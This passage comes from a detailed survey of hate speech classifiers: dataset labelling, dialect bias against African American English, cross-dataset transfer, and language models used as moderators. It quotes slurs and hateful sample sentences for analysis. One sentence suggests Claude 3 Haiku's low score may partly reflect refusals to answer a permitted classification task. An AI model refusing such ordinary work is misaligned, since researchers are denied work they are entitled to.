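Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, investigated which features of AAE cause the classifiers to flag tweets. They trained one version of BERT on each dataset and ran both on 50,000 AAE tweets. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 of the tweets with milder words, such as "man" for "n\*gga".

| Label | Original wording | Milder wording |
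|---|---|---|
| Offensive (Davidson) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Hate speech (Davidson) | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Abusive (Founta) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hateful (Founta) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

The Founta classifier's "hateful" label thus depended mostly on the replaced words. This agrees with the check by Sap's team, in which the correlation between AAE and "hateful" fell from 0.141 to 0.047 when they excluded tweets with "n\*gga" or "n\*ggas". The replacement was imperfect, since it removed all swear words and kept the meaning in only 78% of a sample of 50 tweets. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the test in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. They confirmed that swear words matter but found that the size of the effect depended on the replacement method.

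Harris and colleagues also searched for four kinds of AAE grammar, such as the habitual "be" and "finna". The Davidson classifier labelled 25% to 29% of the tweets with each kind offensive, about the same as the 28.5% for all 50,000 tweets. They conclude that grammar matters little, but the comparison can't show this because nearly all the tweets were AAE, and those without the listed phrases probably had other features of the dialect. A better test, which they recommend for future work, would compare AAE sentences with standard English equivalents.

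Other evidence suggests that swearing isn't the whole problem. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) compared six scoring tools on tweets, YouTube data and spoken interviews. Most were still biased against AAE expressions after the researchers controlled for grammar, word categories and meaning. According to Sabadin and colleagues, four older detectors tested in *HateCheck* correctly classified only 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs but almost all harmless swearing. They suggest that the detectors were trained on many friendly uses of swear words but few of slurs.

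### Language models as moderators and annotators

Whether newer language models share the bias is hard to establish. Some audits gave models AAE tweets and standard English versions written by crowd workers, and found that the models associated the AAE writers with worse traits and jobs. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, object that the crowd workers also made the tweets more formal and removed swear words. In over 10% of the pairs, the AAE version contained more swear words, which alone could explain a harsher response.

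Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, avoided much of this problem by writing 20 short messages in both varieties and changing only features such as "ain't", "gon'" and the habitual "be". Nineteen models then judged whether each message was toxic and whether it expressed anger. All 19 found anger more often in the AAE versions, though the difference was statistically significant for only nine. Eighteen also found toxicity more often, and the average difference across models was 9 percentage points, or about two messages in 20. Grammar and spelling can therefore affect a model's judgment without any swearing, contrary to what Harris's team concluded about the older classifiers. The main weakness is the small number of messages, and asking each model about the same ones 50 times doesn't make up for it. Some of the models are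 also small, and the newest date from 2025.

Specialised moderation models have similar trouble telling harmful messages from harmless ones that look alike. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two current guard models (language models trained to screen messages for harm), in eleven languages. The systems did worse than an individual native-speaking annotator in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. The study compared languages, so it doesn't measure the penalty for AAE.

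Researchers who use language models as annotators usually check a small sample against human labels. Törnberg thinks this is unlikely to reveal the bias. If the human labels come from the Davidson or Founta dataset, a model that penalises African American English could even score better than one that doesn't.

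## Which kinds of abuse classifiers learn to find

### Behind the overall score of 0.90

The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained in 2017 relies mostly on single words and sequences of two or three words. It also uses grammatical patterns, a sentiment score, two measures of reading difficulty, and counts of hashtags, links and mentions. The classifier is a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights to get a probability. The team trained one model per label and gave each tweet the label with the highest probability.

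The classifier's overall F1 was 0.90, although it missed 39% of the hate speech and more than half of its hate speech flags were wrong. The overall score appears to be an average weighted by class size, so hate speech, at only 5.8% of the tweets, has little effect on it. Overall recall was 0.90, and it would have been about 0.92 if the classifier had found all of the hate speech and about 0.86 if it had found none. Because 77% of the tweets are offensive, a program that gave every tweet that label would have a weighted F1 of 0.68 but a macro F1 of only 0.29.

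Davidson and colleagues stress that the classifier labelled only 5% of the offensive tweets as hate speech. In the released file that would be about 960 tweets, more than the roughly 870 hate speech tweets it would label correctly. They also write that the classifier tends to choose milder labels than the annotators did. This is true of the hate speech tweets, 39% of which received a milder label. But that would be only about 560 tweets, fewer than the offensive tweets it labelled as hate speech.

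The team read many of the misclassified tweets. Most of the errors follow from which words a tweet contains:

| Annotators' label | Classifier's label | Typical tweets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Offensive | Attacks without the slurs most closely tied to the hate class | A tweet telling trans people to "go f\*ck your self" |
| Hate speech | Neither | Attacks without any slur or swear word | A tweet saying that people who aren't Anglo-Saxon Protestants "have no right to be alive in the US" |
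| Offensive | Hate speech | Everyday talk or rap lyrics with several slurs | "These h\*es be lyin to all of us n\*ggas" |
| Neither | Offensive or hate speech | Harmless mentions of race or sexuality | "As a gay man it's awesome to see an openly queer actor" |

The classifier did best on anti-Black racism and homophobia, which are common in the dataset and often involve the same few slurs. It did worse on rarer targets, such as the Chinese people attacked in a tweet saying "Chinatown should be bulldozed". Some apparent errors were the annotators' mistakes, such as the label on the tweet about curiosity.

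Davidson and colleagues don't say which tweets their scores come from. They used five-fold cross-validation, which means training on four fifths of the data, testing on the remaining fifth and rotating the parts, and they held out 10% of the tweets for evaluation. They then trained the final model on the entire dataset and used it to label every tweet. If the 0.90 comes from this last step, the classifier had already seen the correct labels and would probably do worse on new tweets. If it comes from the held-out 10%, the recall of 0.61 is based on about 143 hate speech tweets and has a margin of error of about eight points in either direction.

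Later results make 0.90 plausible for unseen tweets. *HateCheck* reports a weighted F1 of 0.907 for BERT on held-out Davidson tweets with all three labels. But BERT is a stronger model than a logistic regression, so this doesn't show whether a logistic regression would also reach 0.90.

### Word lists and trained models

If a classifier mostly learns which words are abusive, a word list should do almost as well. On OLID, the 861-word list that Caselli and colleagues used reached a macro F1 of 0.722, and another list, with 563 words, reached 0.735. Both beat a simpler trained classifier, a linear support vector machine, which scored 0.690. The 563-word list had a slight advantage because its makers had taken some of its words from OLID's training tweets.

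Caselli and colleagues then ran the 861-word list against the AbuseEval labels for the same 860 test tweets. One can work out the number of flags from the precision and recall they report:

| Test labels | Detector | Tweets flagged | Correct flags | Share of offensive or abusive tweets found | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID (240 offensive) | Word list | 213 | 134 | 56% | 0.722 |
| OLID (240 offensive) | Best BERT system | 236 | 179 | 75% | 0.828 |
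| AbuseEval (178 abusive) | Word list | 213 | 92 | 52% | 0.657 |
| AbuseEval (178 abusive) | Standard BERT | 120 | 79 | 45% | 0.716 |

The word list flags the same 213 tweets in both tests, so its score fell only because the labels changed. It flags 42, or about two thirds, of the 62 test tweets that AbuseEval moved from offensive to not abusive, and the new labels turned those correct flags into errors. Only 52% of the tweets that stayed abusive contain a listed word. AbuseEval therefore relabelled tweets with swear words as not abusive more often than other tweets, as Caselli and colleagues had intended. A small part of the fall comes from having fewer abusive tweets, which makes high precision harder to reach, but that alone would have lowered the macro F1 only to about 0.71.

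Caselli and colleagues conclude that their labels capture something other than the presence of profanity. The 42 tweets support this, but the comparison with BERT adds little. BERT's score fell by 0.112 from OLID to AbuseEval and the word list's by 0.065, so the gap between them narrowed. The two BERT systems differ, though, since one won a competition and the other is a standard version whose scores are averages of five runs.

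On AbuseEval, the word list also found more of the abusive tweets than BERT. BERT did better overall because it wrongly flagged about 41 tweets, compared with 121 for the list. BERT seems to have learned when a swear word is harmless, but it didn't learn to find much of the abuse that the list misses.

The BERT recall that Caselli and colleagues report for non-abusive tweets, 0.772 ± 0.678, is a misprint. If 0.678 is a standard deviation, it is impossible, because the standard deviation of five numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.55. The 0.772 is also wrong, since the recall calculated from the other figures is about 0.94, which also matches the published macro F1.

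### Too few examples, or too hard?

Caselli and colleagues also trained BERT to tell explicit and implicit abuse apart. They did this once with the AbuseEval labels and once with the earlier labels, which depended only on profanity:

| Labels | Class | Training tweets | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | Not abusive | 10,491 | 0.864 | 0.936 |
| AbuseEval | Explicit | 2,023 | 0.640 | 0.509 |
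| AbuseEval | Implicit | 726 | 0.234 | 0.098 |
| Profanity rule | Not offensive | 8,840 | 0.868 | 0.867 |
| Profanity rule | Explicit | 2,901 | 0.637 | 0.671 |
| Profanity rule | Implicit | 1,499 | 0.240 | 0.225 |

A recall of 0.098 means that BERT found about 7 of the 72 implicit test tweets. It labelled about 30 tweets implicit, so most of those labels were wrong. It still did better than chance, since only 8.4% of the test tweets were implicit. Recall varied by ± 0.092 across the five runs, so some runs probably found hardly any implicit tweets.

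Caselli and colleagues suggest that the classifier misses implicit abuse because the training set has few implicit tweets and because implicit abuse is complex. The results under the profanity rule give some support to the first explanation. With about twice as many implicit training tweets, recall more than doubled while precision stayed the same. However, the labels had also changed, and recall under the profanity rule varied by ± 0.156.

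Implicit abuse also seems harder to learn. Under the profanity rule, 1,499 tweets are implicit, about three quarters as many as the 2,023 explicit tweets in AbuseEval, but recall on them was less than half as high (0.225 against 0.509). People also find these tweets hard to classify. The students who relabelled them for Parent and colleagues often disagreed, which the researchers attribute partly to how varied implicit hate is.

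Inconsistent labels may be a third cause, because the annotator seems to have applied a different standard to the training tweets than to the test tweets.

Training BERT with only 726 explicit tweets could separate the causes, but Caselli and colleagues didn't run this test. If BERT still found around 40% of the explicit test tweets, a shortage of examples couldn't be the main reason it finds only 10% of the implicit ones. If it found only 15% of the explicit tweets, the shortage would explain most of the gap.

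### Hate without hate words

Rahman and colleagues trained BERT on most of their own dataset, rather than on Davidson or Founta, and tested it on the rest. F1 for detecting hateful tweets was 47.8 out of 100 on test tweets that contained a known hate word and 26.7 on those that didn't.

The second figure is based on only 15 hateful tweets, of which BERT found four. If it had found one more while flagging the same number of tweets, F1 would have risen to 33. Its recall was 27%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 52%.

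The difference in F1 is also a poor measure here because hate is much rarer among the tweets without hate words (15 of 309) than among those with them (119 of 637). If BERT had had the same recall and false positive rate in both groups, its F1 without hate words would have been about 22, even lower than the real figure. Recall is a better comparison, and it was 55% with hate words and 27% without. Two older types of model also had lower recall without hate words, but they were tested on the same 15 hateful tweets, so their results add little evidence.

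Yin and Zubiaga found the same weakness when they trained BERT on all three datasets, with the labels converted to abuse (including hate speech), offensive and normal. The macro F1 was 0.634 for AbuseEval, 0.752 for Davidson and 0.738 for Founta. BERT usually labelled abuse as normal when it contained no listed word, and often labelled it as offensive when it did. It missed abuse without listed words more often than it wrongly flagged harmless tweets that contained them.

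The Davidson dataset is of little use for measuring how often classifiers miss hate speech that contains no listed word. By Yin and Zubiaga's count, only 22 of its 1,430 hate speech tweets contain no listed word, so a test set with a tenth of the data would have about two. But the dataset is good for teaching a classifier about harmless uses of listed words. Almost all of its "neither" tweets contain one, and BERT wrongly flagged such tweets much less often after training on Davidson than after training on Founta or AbuseEval.

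### Slurs, negation and counter-speech

Tests on held-out tweets can't reveal errors on kinds of tweets that a dataset lacks. *HateCheck*, by Paul Röttger and colleagues, therefore tests classifiers on 3,728 short texts written for the purpose. The team interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, then wrote 18 tests with hateful texts and 11 with harmless texts that resemble them. The researchers made most of the texts by inserting the names of seven groups, such as women, Muslims and immigrants, into templates.

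They trained one BERT model on the Davidson dataset and one on the Founta dataset, merging every label except hate speech into "not hateful". On held-out tweets, the models had almost the same macro F1, 70.8 and 70.3. These are some of their results on the new texts, given as the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | Example | Trained on Davidson | Trained on Founta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful slurs | "You are just a [slur] to me." | 60.4 | 41.0 |
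| Reclaimed slurs | "I'm the freshest n\*gga in the room." | 39.5 | 33.3 |
| Harmless swearing | "Sh\*t, I forgot my keys" | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Implicit hate | "[Group] belong in a zoo." | 71.4 | 61.4 |
| Neutral mentions of a group | "I live with two [group]." | 20.6 | 58.7 |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die." | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 26.6 | 32.9 |
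| Counter-speech that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." | 29.1 | 29.8 |

The Davidson model classified 63.2% of all the texts correctly, and the Founta model 60.2%. Labeling every text hateful would have been more accurate than either model, because 68.8% of the texts are hateful.

The Davidson model flagged 71.4% of the implicit hate, a surprisingly high share after the AbuseEval results, but it also flagged 79.4% of the neutral mentions. Its predictions seem to have depended on the name of a group rather than on what the sentence said about it. It also flagged about 60% of both hateful and reclaimed slurs. The Founta model flagged 61.4% of the implicit hate and 41.3% of the neutral mentions, so it distinguished them to some extent.

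The results for individual slurs reflect the training labels. The Davidson model correctly classified 89.5% of the reclaimed uses of "n\*gga", all of "b\*tch" and none of "f\*g". Davidson's workers had usually labelled tweets containing the first two words as offensive, which counts as "not hateful" here. The Founta model misclassified every reclaimed use of "n\*gga". The section on African American English covers dialect errors of this kind.

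The Davidson model classified 34.9% of texts about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other six groups, even though the sentences differed only in the group's name. The labels may also explain this gap, since Davidson's workers had tended to treat sexist language as offensive rather than hateful. The Founta model did worst on texts about disabled people (37.1% correct) and second worst on texts about women (52.3%).

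These percentages aren't error rates for Twitter, where counter-speech may be less common than in *HateCheck* and is seldom so neatly phrased. The datasets also aren't the only cause of the low scores. Perspective, Google's commercial detector, scored even lower in December 2020 on quoted counter-speech (15.6%) and negated hate (3.8%).

### Current models

Language models can now classify tweets from written instructions, without training on a labelled dataset, but in 2024 they still had obvious trouble with implicit hate. *ImpScore* (2024), which introduced a measure of how implicit a sentence is, reports that GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B recognised fewer hateful sentences as the sentences became more implicit. Adding a few examples to the prompt sometimes helped a lot. In *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (2024), examples raised Claude 3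 Haiku's score on a dataset of implicit hate from 15.8 to 72.2 out of 100, but GPT-3.5's only from 72.0 to 75.3. Claude's low score without examples may partly reflect refusals to answer.

The three small models that Melis and colleagues tested in 2025 still misclassified 77% to 94% of counter-speech that quotes hate. On implicit hate, Mistral was wrong 42% of the time, Flan-T5 29%, and Llama 3 at most about 6%. However, Llama 3 misclassified 71% of reclaimed slurs.

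By September 2026, most of these errors had disappeared. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four inexpensive Chinese models on *HateCheck* and found balanced accuracies of 95.3% to 96.6%, compared with 56% and 57% for the two BERT models. Even MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which Wang and Song single out for its errors on quoted counter-speech, classified 84% of such cases correctly.

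All four models were wrong on the same 26 texts, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of groups that *HateCheck* doesn't protect, such as "You are human garbage." *HateCheck* labels this abuse as not hateful, but the models labeled it as hate speech. In 2017, Davidson and colleagues wanted classifiers to learn this distinction between hate speech and other abuse. The errors here seem to come from a different definition of hate speech rather than a failure to understand the text.

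Models still miss hate against women more often than hate against other groups, though the gap has shrunk. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 flagged "I have so much disdain for these trans people" but described the same sentence about women as personal dislike. The gap didn't reliably close when the prompt included *HateCheck*'s definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. These models were not trained specifically on the Davidson labels, so those labels can't be the whole explanation.

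The results probably overstate how well current models handle veiled abuse. *HateCheck* has been public since 2020, so the models may have seen its texts in training, and even its implicit examples name the group they attack. None of these studies tested a current model on AbuseEval's implicit tweets. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* found that GPT-5.1 could find most of the hate in ordinary tweets only with very low precision.

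Researchers still describe implicit hate as the harder problem, including in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), but the studies that paper cites for this date from 2021 and 2023. Its method has a language model write background information about a post before a classifier judges the post. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) divides implicit hate into shallow, targeted and context-dependent kinds. It argues that shallow cases are easy even for simple classifiers, while handling the other two in the same way makes detection harder. A better model may not be enough for context-dependent tweets, because a model that sees only the tweet lacks the conversation around it, which AbuseEval's annotators usually lacked too.

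## Testing on other datasets and on ordinary tweets

Most of the scores so far come from test tweets that the same team collected and labelled along with the training tweets. These scores don't measure how well a classifier performs on tweets sampled in another way or labelled with another team's idea of abuse. In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another, which changes both the sampling and the labelling. A low score can mean that the classifier learned something too narrow, or only that the two teams used their labels for different kinds of posts.

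### Labels that only partly overlap

Davidson's "offensive", Founta's "abusive" and AbuseEval's "explicit abuse" cover different posts despite their similar names, as the comparison of four tweets in the section on AbuseEval shows. AbuseEval also has no label for hate speech. Davidson's workers label a racist slur aimed at someone as hate speech and Founta's label it as hateful, but AbuseEval puts it in the same class as "Go to hell!".

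Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, made some of these differences visible. They trained BERT on OLID's questions and had it label every tweet in the other datasets:

| Class | Tweets that the OLID classifier called offensive | Tweets that it called untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: hate speech | 84.1% | 3.4% |
| Davidson: offensive | 86.9% | 7.5% |
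| Davidson: neither | 30.6% | 20.4% |
| Founta: hateful | 78.1% | 5.9% |
| Founta: abusive | 97.3% | 26.0% |
| Founta: normal | 9.2% | 24.8% |

The classifier put about a quarter of Founta's abusive tweets in the untargeted class, compared with one in thirteen of Davidson's offensive tweets. This fits Founta's definition, which includes swearing at nothing in particular. Under AbuseEval's rules, roughly 7,000 of Founta's 27,150 abusive tweets would be labelled "not abusive". This estimate is rough because the classifier scored a macro F1 of only 0.70 at telling targeted from untargeted tweets.

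Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared the wording of classes in six datasets, including Davidson's but not Founta's or OLID. They turned each post into a list of numbers with FastText, which gives similar numbers to words used in similar ways. They then averaged the lists in each class and measured the distances between the averages.

Davidson's hate speech class was closest to the hate speech classes of two other datasets. Its offensive class was closest to a collection of misogynistic tweets, followed by the sexist tweets of Waseem and Hovy. Neither Davidson class was among the other's five nearest classes. The offensive class's similarity to misogynistic and sexist tweets fits Davidson and colleagues' suspicion that workers had labelled sexist tweets as offensive. A researcher training a misogyny detector might therefore find more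 useful examples in Davidson's offensive class than in its hate class.

The team also measured how similar the posts within each class are to one another, and took high similarity as a sign of a well-defined category. Waseem and Hovy's racist tweets were the most similar to one another of any class, but a single account wrote 99% of them, which explains the similarity regardless of how well the category was defined.

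### What happens when every label becomes yes or no

For cross-dataset tests, researchers usually merge the labels into "abusive" and "not abusive", but they don't all do it the same way. Swamy and colleagues counted Founta's spam as not abusive, which gave them 32.1% abusive tweets. Wiegand and colleagues used a smaller version of the dataset, in which 14.1% were abusive. For Davidson, Swamy and colleagues report 77.4% abusive, but that is the share of the offensive class alone. Including hate speech brings it to 83.2%.

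An experiment by Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, shows how much the merged score can hide. They trained BERT on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or normal. The test set combined the Founta tweets, without spam, and the racist and sexist tweets of Waseem and Hovy. The macro F1 was about 0.90, which looks excellent for a classifier that had never seen a tweet in training. The results for each class look different:

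| Test class | Tweets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Founta: normal | 53,851 | 96% |
| Founta: abusive | 27,150 | 94% |
| Founta: hateful | 4,965 | 62% |
| Waseem and Hovy: racist | 1,976 | 35% |
| Waseem and Hovy: sexist | 3,430 | 26% |

The classifier missed 38% of the hateful tweets and about three quarters of the sexist ones. Founta's abusive class is so large that these misses hardly affect the total. Someone who merged only the two Founta classes would report that the classifier finds 89% of the abuse, and a reader might reasonably assume the same rate for hate speech.

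Some of the misses come from the definitions. The Wikipedia workers were asked whether a comment was so rude or disrespectful that it might make people leave the discussion, and a calmly worded sexist remark may not meet that test. Waseem and Hovy's tweets are also an imperfect benchmark. When Caselli and colleagues applied their own guidelines to a sample of them, about 38% didn't seem abusive.

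### Transfer between the Twitter datasets

Swamy's team trained a BERT model on each of four Twitter datasets and tested it on all four. These are the macro F1 scores, out of 100:

| Trained on | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID | Tested on Waseem and Hovy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 93.5 | 91.6 | 68.5 | 69.3 |
| Founta | 75.6 | 93.4 | 74.5 | 60.5 |
| OLID | 73.1 | 91.6 | 77.4 | 62.7 |
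| Waseem and Hovy | 53.0 | 58.2 | 59.8 | 87.6 |

The scores are easiest to compare down each column, where the test tweets are the same. The OLID model did much better on the Founta tweets than on held-out OLID tweets because the Founta tweets are easier to classify. Founta's abusive tweets are mostly explicit, and its normal tweets are mostly free of swearing.

Models transfer better from Davidson to Founta than from Founta to Davidson. A model trained on Davidson scored only 1.8 points lower on the Founta tweets than a model trained on Founta. In the other direction, the loss was 18 points. Most of this difference comes from Davidson's harmless tweets, which contain Hatebase words that models trained on the other datasets tend to flag. The model trained on OLID wrongly flagged 31% of these tweets, but only 9% of Founta's normal tweets.

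Swamy and colleagues conclude that datasets with a larger share of abusive tweets produce models that transfer better, and so advise against filling a dataset with harmless posts to imitate real life. The evidence for this is thin. Davidson has by far the largest share of abuse, but its model did worse than Founta's on OLID and only matched OLID's on Founta. It was clearly the best only on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. Four datasets are also too few to separate the effect of the share of abuse from the effects of everything else that makes Davidson unusual.

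Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko tested the effect of the share of abuse more directly, by keeping all toxic Wikipedia comments and varying the number of normal ones. With more normal comments in training, the classifier found less of every kind of abuse and wrongly flagged fewer normal tweets. Macro F1 barely changed, from 0.896 with equal numbers to 0.899 with ten normal comments per toxic one. A larger share of abuse in training therefore seems to make a classifier flag more, which improves or worsens its results depending on the test. Tripling the training data at a fixed ratio made no difference.

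The researchers did find one change that reduced both kinds of error. More than half of the comments were about running Wikipedia, on topics such as edits and deleted pages. Dropping the harmless ones among these raised the share of hateful tweets that the classifier found from 62% to 67%, and its accuracy on normal tweets from 96% to 97%. The gain is small, but just changing the ratio of harmful to harmless comments couldn't have produced it.

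Swamy's team also suggest that Founta and OLID transfer well to each other because they contain similar tweets. They searched the Founta file for OLID's search terms and found about 6,600 matches, less than 7% of the file. The same terms match about 87% of OLID, so the overlap is too small to explain much. A shared vocabulary of explicit insults seems a likelier reason.

### Same platform, different results

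Wiegand and colleagues ran a similar test on their six datasets with a simpler classifier. A model trained on Founta scored 84.7 on a large set of Wikipedia comments, only 3.5 points below a model trained on those comments. A model trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored 60.9 on Founta, 26 points below a model trained on Founta itself, although both datasets come from Twitter.

Studies disagree about whether the source of a text or the sampling method matters more. *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, by Razo and Kübler, concluded that the source does, and *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), a survey of the field, repeats that conclusion for transfer. Wiegand's figures suggest that sampling matters more. Performance dropped little from Twitter to Wikipedia when the sampling was similar and the abuse mostly explicit, and staying on Twitter didn't improve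 results for a dataset built around a few topics and three busy accounts. Probably neither factor matters more in general, because each study varied its main factor over a wider range than the other factor.

The type of label also matters. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (*How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models*, 2021) compared 1,698 classifiers across nine datasets and found that "toxic", "abusive" and "offensive" transfer better than "hate speech". Swear words are much the same everywhere, while hate speech depends on which groups a dataset covers and how its makers define an attack on them. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of such experiments, found them too inconsistent to show which other properties of a dataset help.

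To make the comparison fairer, Wich, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets*, took the same number of tweets from each of five English datasets: Davidson, Founta, OLID, Waseem and Hovy's, and a collection about East Asia and COVID-19. They trained a BERT model on each dataset and tested it on all five and on a combined test set. The Davidson model scored highest on the combined set, but the Founta and OLID models scored more consistently across the individual sets, so Wich and colleagues recommend those two datasets for building general classifiers.

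The recommendation seems sensible, since the combined score favours the Davidson model. A fifth of the combined test set is Davidson tweets, on which that model has a large advantage, as Swamy's results show. Wich and colleagues also report that the Founta model missed a sexist tweet that the Davidson model caught, and suspect that it detects sexism poorly. One tweet is weak evidence, but Founta's weak results on Waseem and Hovy's mostly sexist tweets fit the suspicion.

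### From AbuseEval to hate speech

Caselli and colleagues used a cross-dataset test to argue that their new labels were better than OLID's. They trained BERT once on the OLID labels and once on the AbuseEval labels, then tested both models on tweets from HatEval, a 2019 competition on detecting hate speech against immigrants and women. They treated "offensive" and "abusive" as equivalent to hate speech. For comparison, they also trained BERT on HatEval's own training tweets.

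| Training labels | Macro F1 | Hateful tweets found | Other tweets correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 0.591 | 51.0% | 67.2% |
| OLID | 0.528 | 71.2% | 40.2% |
| HatEval | 0.514 | 95.0% | 25.4% |

The AbuseEval model has the best macro F1 and would have placed second in the competition. But the three models differ mainly in how readily they flag tweets. The HatEval model flagged nearly everything, and the AbuseEval model missed half of the hate speech. The average of the last two columns is balanced accuracy, which is 59.1% for AbuseEval, 55.7% for OLID and 60.2% for HatEval. By this measure, training on HatEval's own data worked slightly better than training on AbuseEval, and all three models are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

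The comparison between AbuseEval and OLID is more informative because they share the same training tweets and differ only in the labels. AbuseEval scored higher on both measures, so removing the "offensive" label from 1,651 training tweets did seem to help. Caselli and colleagues reread only the tweets that OLID had already labelled offensive, so AbuseEval can't capture abuse that OLID missed, though they see the higher scores as a clear sign that it does. The improvement must come from the tweets whose "offensive" label they removed, many of which were harmless swearing.

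The test is also a poor measure of how well a classifier detects implicit abuse. In a sample that Caselli and colleagues checked, up to 98% of HatEval's hateful tweets were explicit. A classifier could learn nothing from AbuseEval's implicit tweets and still do just as well on HatEval.

### What a lower base rate does to precision

All these test sets contain a far higher proportion of abuse than Twitter does, and precision falls when abuse is rarer, as in the example in the first section. That example assumed a false positive rate of 5%, and the published scores of the classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained in 2017 imply nearly the same rate. In 100,000 tweets with the mix of the Davidson file, 5,800 are hate speech and 94,200 aren't. With a recall of 61%, the classifier finds 3,538 of the hateful tweets. Its precision is 44%, so these are 44% of the tweets it flags. It therefore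 flags 8,041 tweets, 4,503 of them wrongly, which gives a false positive rate of 4,503 / 94,200, or 4.8%.

About 400 of every 100,000 ordinary English tweets are hateful. At the same rates, the classifier would find 244 of them and wrongly flag about 4,760 harmless ones. Its precision would be 4.9%, so about 19 of every 20 flags would be wrong. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.25%.

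The false positive rate on ordinary tweets would probably be lower, because they contain fewer slurs. Swamy's results support this. The false positive rate of their Davidson model, calculated from its accuracy and macro F1, was about 11% on the Davidson dataset but only about 6% on Founta, whose harmless tweets came mostly from a random sample. That model looked for any kind of abuse, so these rates don't apply to hate speech detection, but the rate there should also be lower on ordinary tweets.

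Recall would probably be lower too, since the classifier learned hate speech only from tweets with a Hatebase word. Some rough assumptions show how the two changes have opposite effects. Suppose there are ten merely offensive tweets for each hateful one, and the classifier calls 5% of the offensive ones hate speech, as it did in 2017.

| Assumptions for 100,000 ordinary tweets | Hateful tweets found | Wrong flags | Precision |
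|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and false positive rate as in the Davidson file | 244 | 4,761 | 5% |
| Wrong flags for 5% of offensive and 2% of neutral tweets | 244 | 2,112 | 10% |
| Wrong flags for 5% of offensive and 0.2% of neutral tweets | 244 | 391 | 38% |
| The same, with recall reduced to 33% | 132 | 391 | 25% |

The 2% is roughly the share of innocuous Davidson tweets that the classifier flagged. The 0.2% assumes that it can flag only tweets with a listed word, which make up about 8% of Founta's tweets that aren't abusive or hateful. The 33% assumes that it finds 61% of the hateful tweets with a listed word, which make up 54% of Founta's hateful tweets, and none of the rest. The last row is the most realistic of the four, though it's still a guess. It doesn't account for changes in slang since 2017 or topics that the training tweets didn't cover.

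A classifier can also have higher precision on a dataset that suits it less well, if more of that dataset's tweets are abusive. The OLID classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets at three times the rate in Davidson as in Founta, but 93% of its flags were correct in Davidson, compared with about 83% in Founta.

### Detection on a random day of Twitter

In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues tested publicly available detectors on their random samples of tweets instead of relying on these assumptions. The detectors included up to five popular open-source classifiers per language, Perspective, and two language models that received only written instructions, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B. They also tested the detectors on a pool of existing hate speech datasets and on *HateCheck*.

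The researchers measured average precision. They sorted the tweets by the detector's score, from highest to lowest. Going down the list, they calculated the precision each time more hateful tweets turned up, then averaged it over all levels of recall. This avoids having to choose a threshold. A detector that sorted the tweets at random would have an average precision equal to the share of hateful tweets.

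Across all languages and countries, average precision was 87.2% on *HateCheck*, 40% on the existing datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. These are the results for English and for users in the United States:

| Detector | *HateCheck* | Existing English datasets | Random English tweets | Random US tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.5% | 38.8% | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| Aya 23 8B | 87.4% | 36.1% | 3.5% | 4.7% |
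| Best open-source classifier | 82.2% | 38.2% | 9.0% | 9.8% |
| Perspective | 95.1% | 58.9% | 10.1% | 12.3% |

Part of the fall occurs because average precision depends on how common hateful texts are. They make up 68.8% of *HateCheck*, so random sorting would give an average precision of about 69% there, but only 0.4% on random English tweets. Perspective's 10.1% is about 25 times as good as chance, but people who used the detectors to find hate speech on Twitter would still mostly find other tweets.

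Differences in how common hate speech is also complicate comparisons between countries. Perspective reached 42.9% on Indian tweets, and Tonneau and colleagues suggest that existing datasets cover the kinds of hate common in India, such as attacks on religious groups, better than they cover American political hate. Across the twelve samples, detectors tended to do better where the targets in existing datasets more closely matched those in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76). But hate speech is also three to four times as common in the Indian sample, and Perspective's score there is again roughly 25 times chance, so the higher base rate could account for much of the difference.

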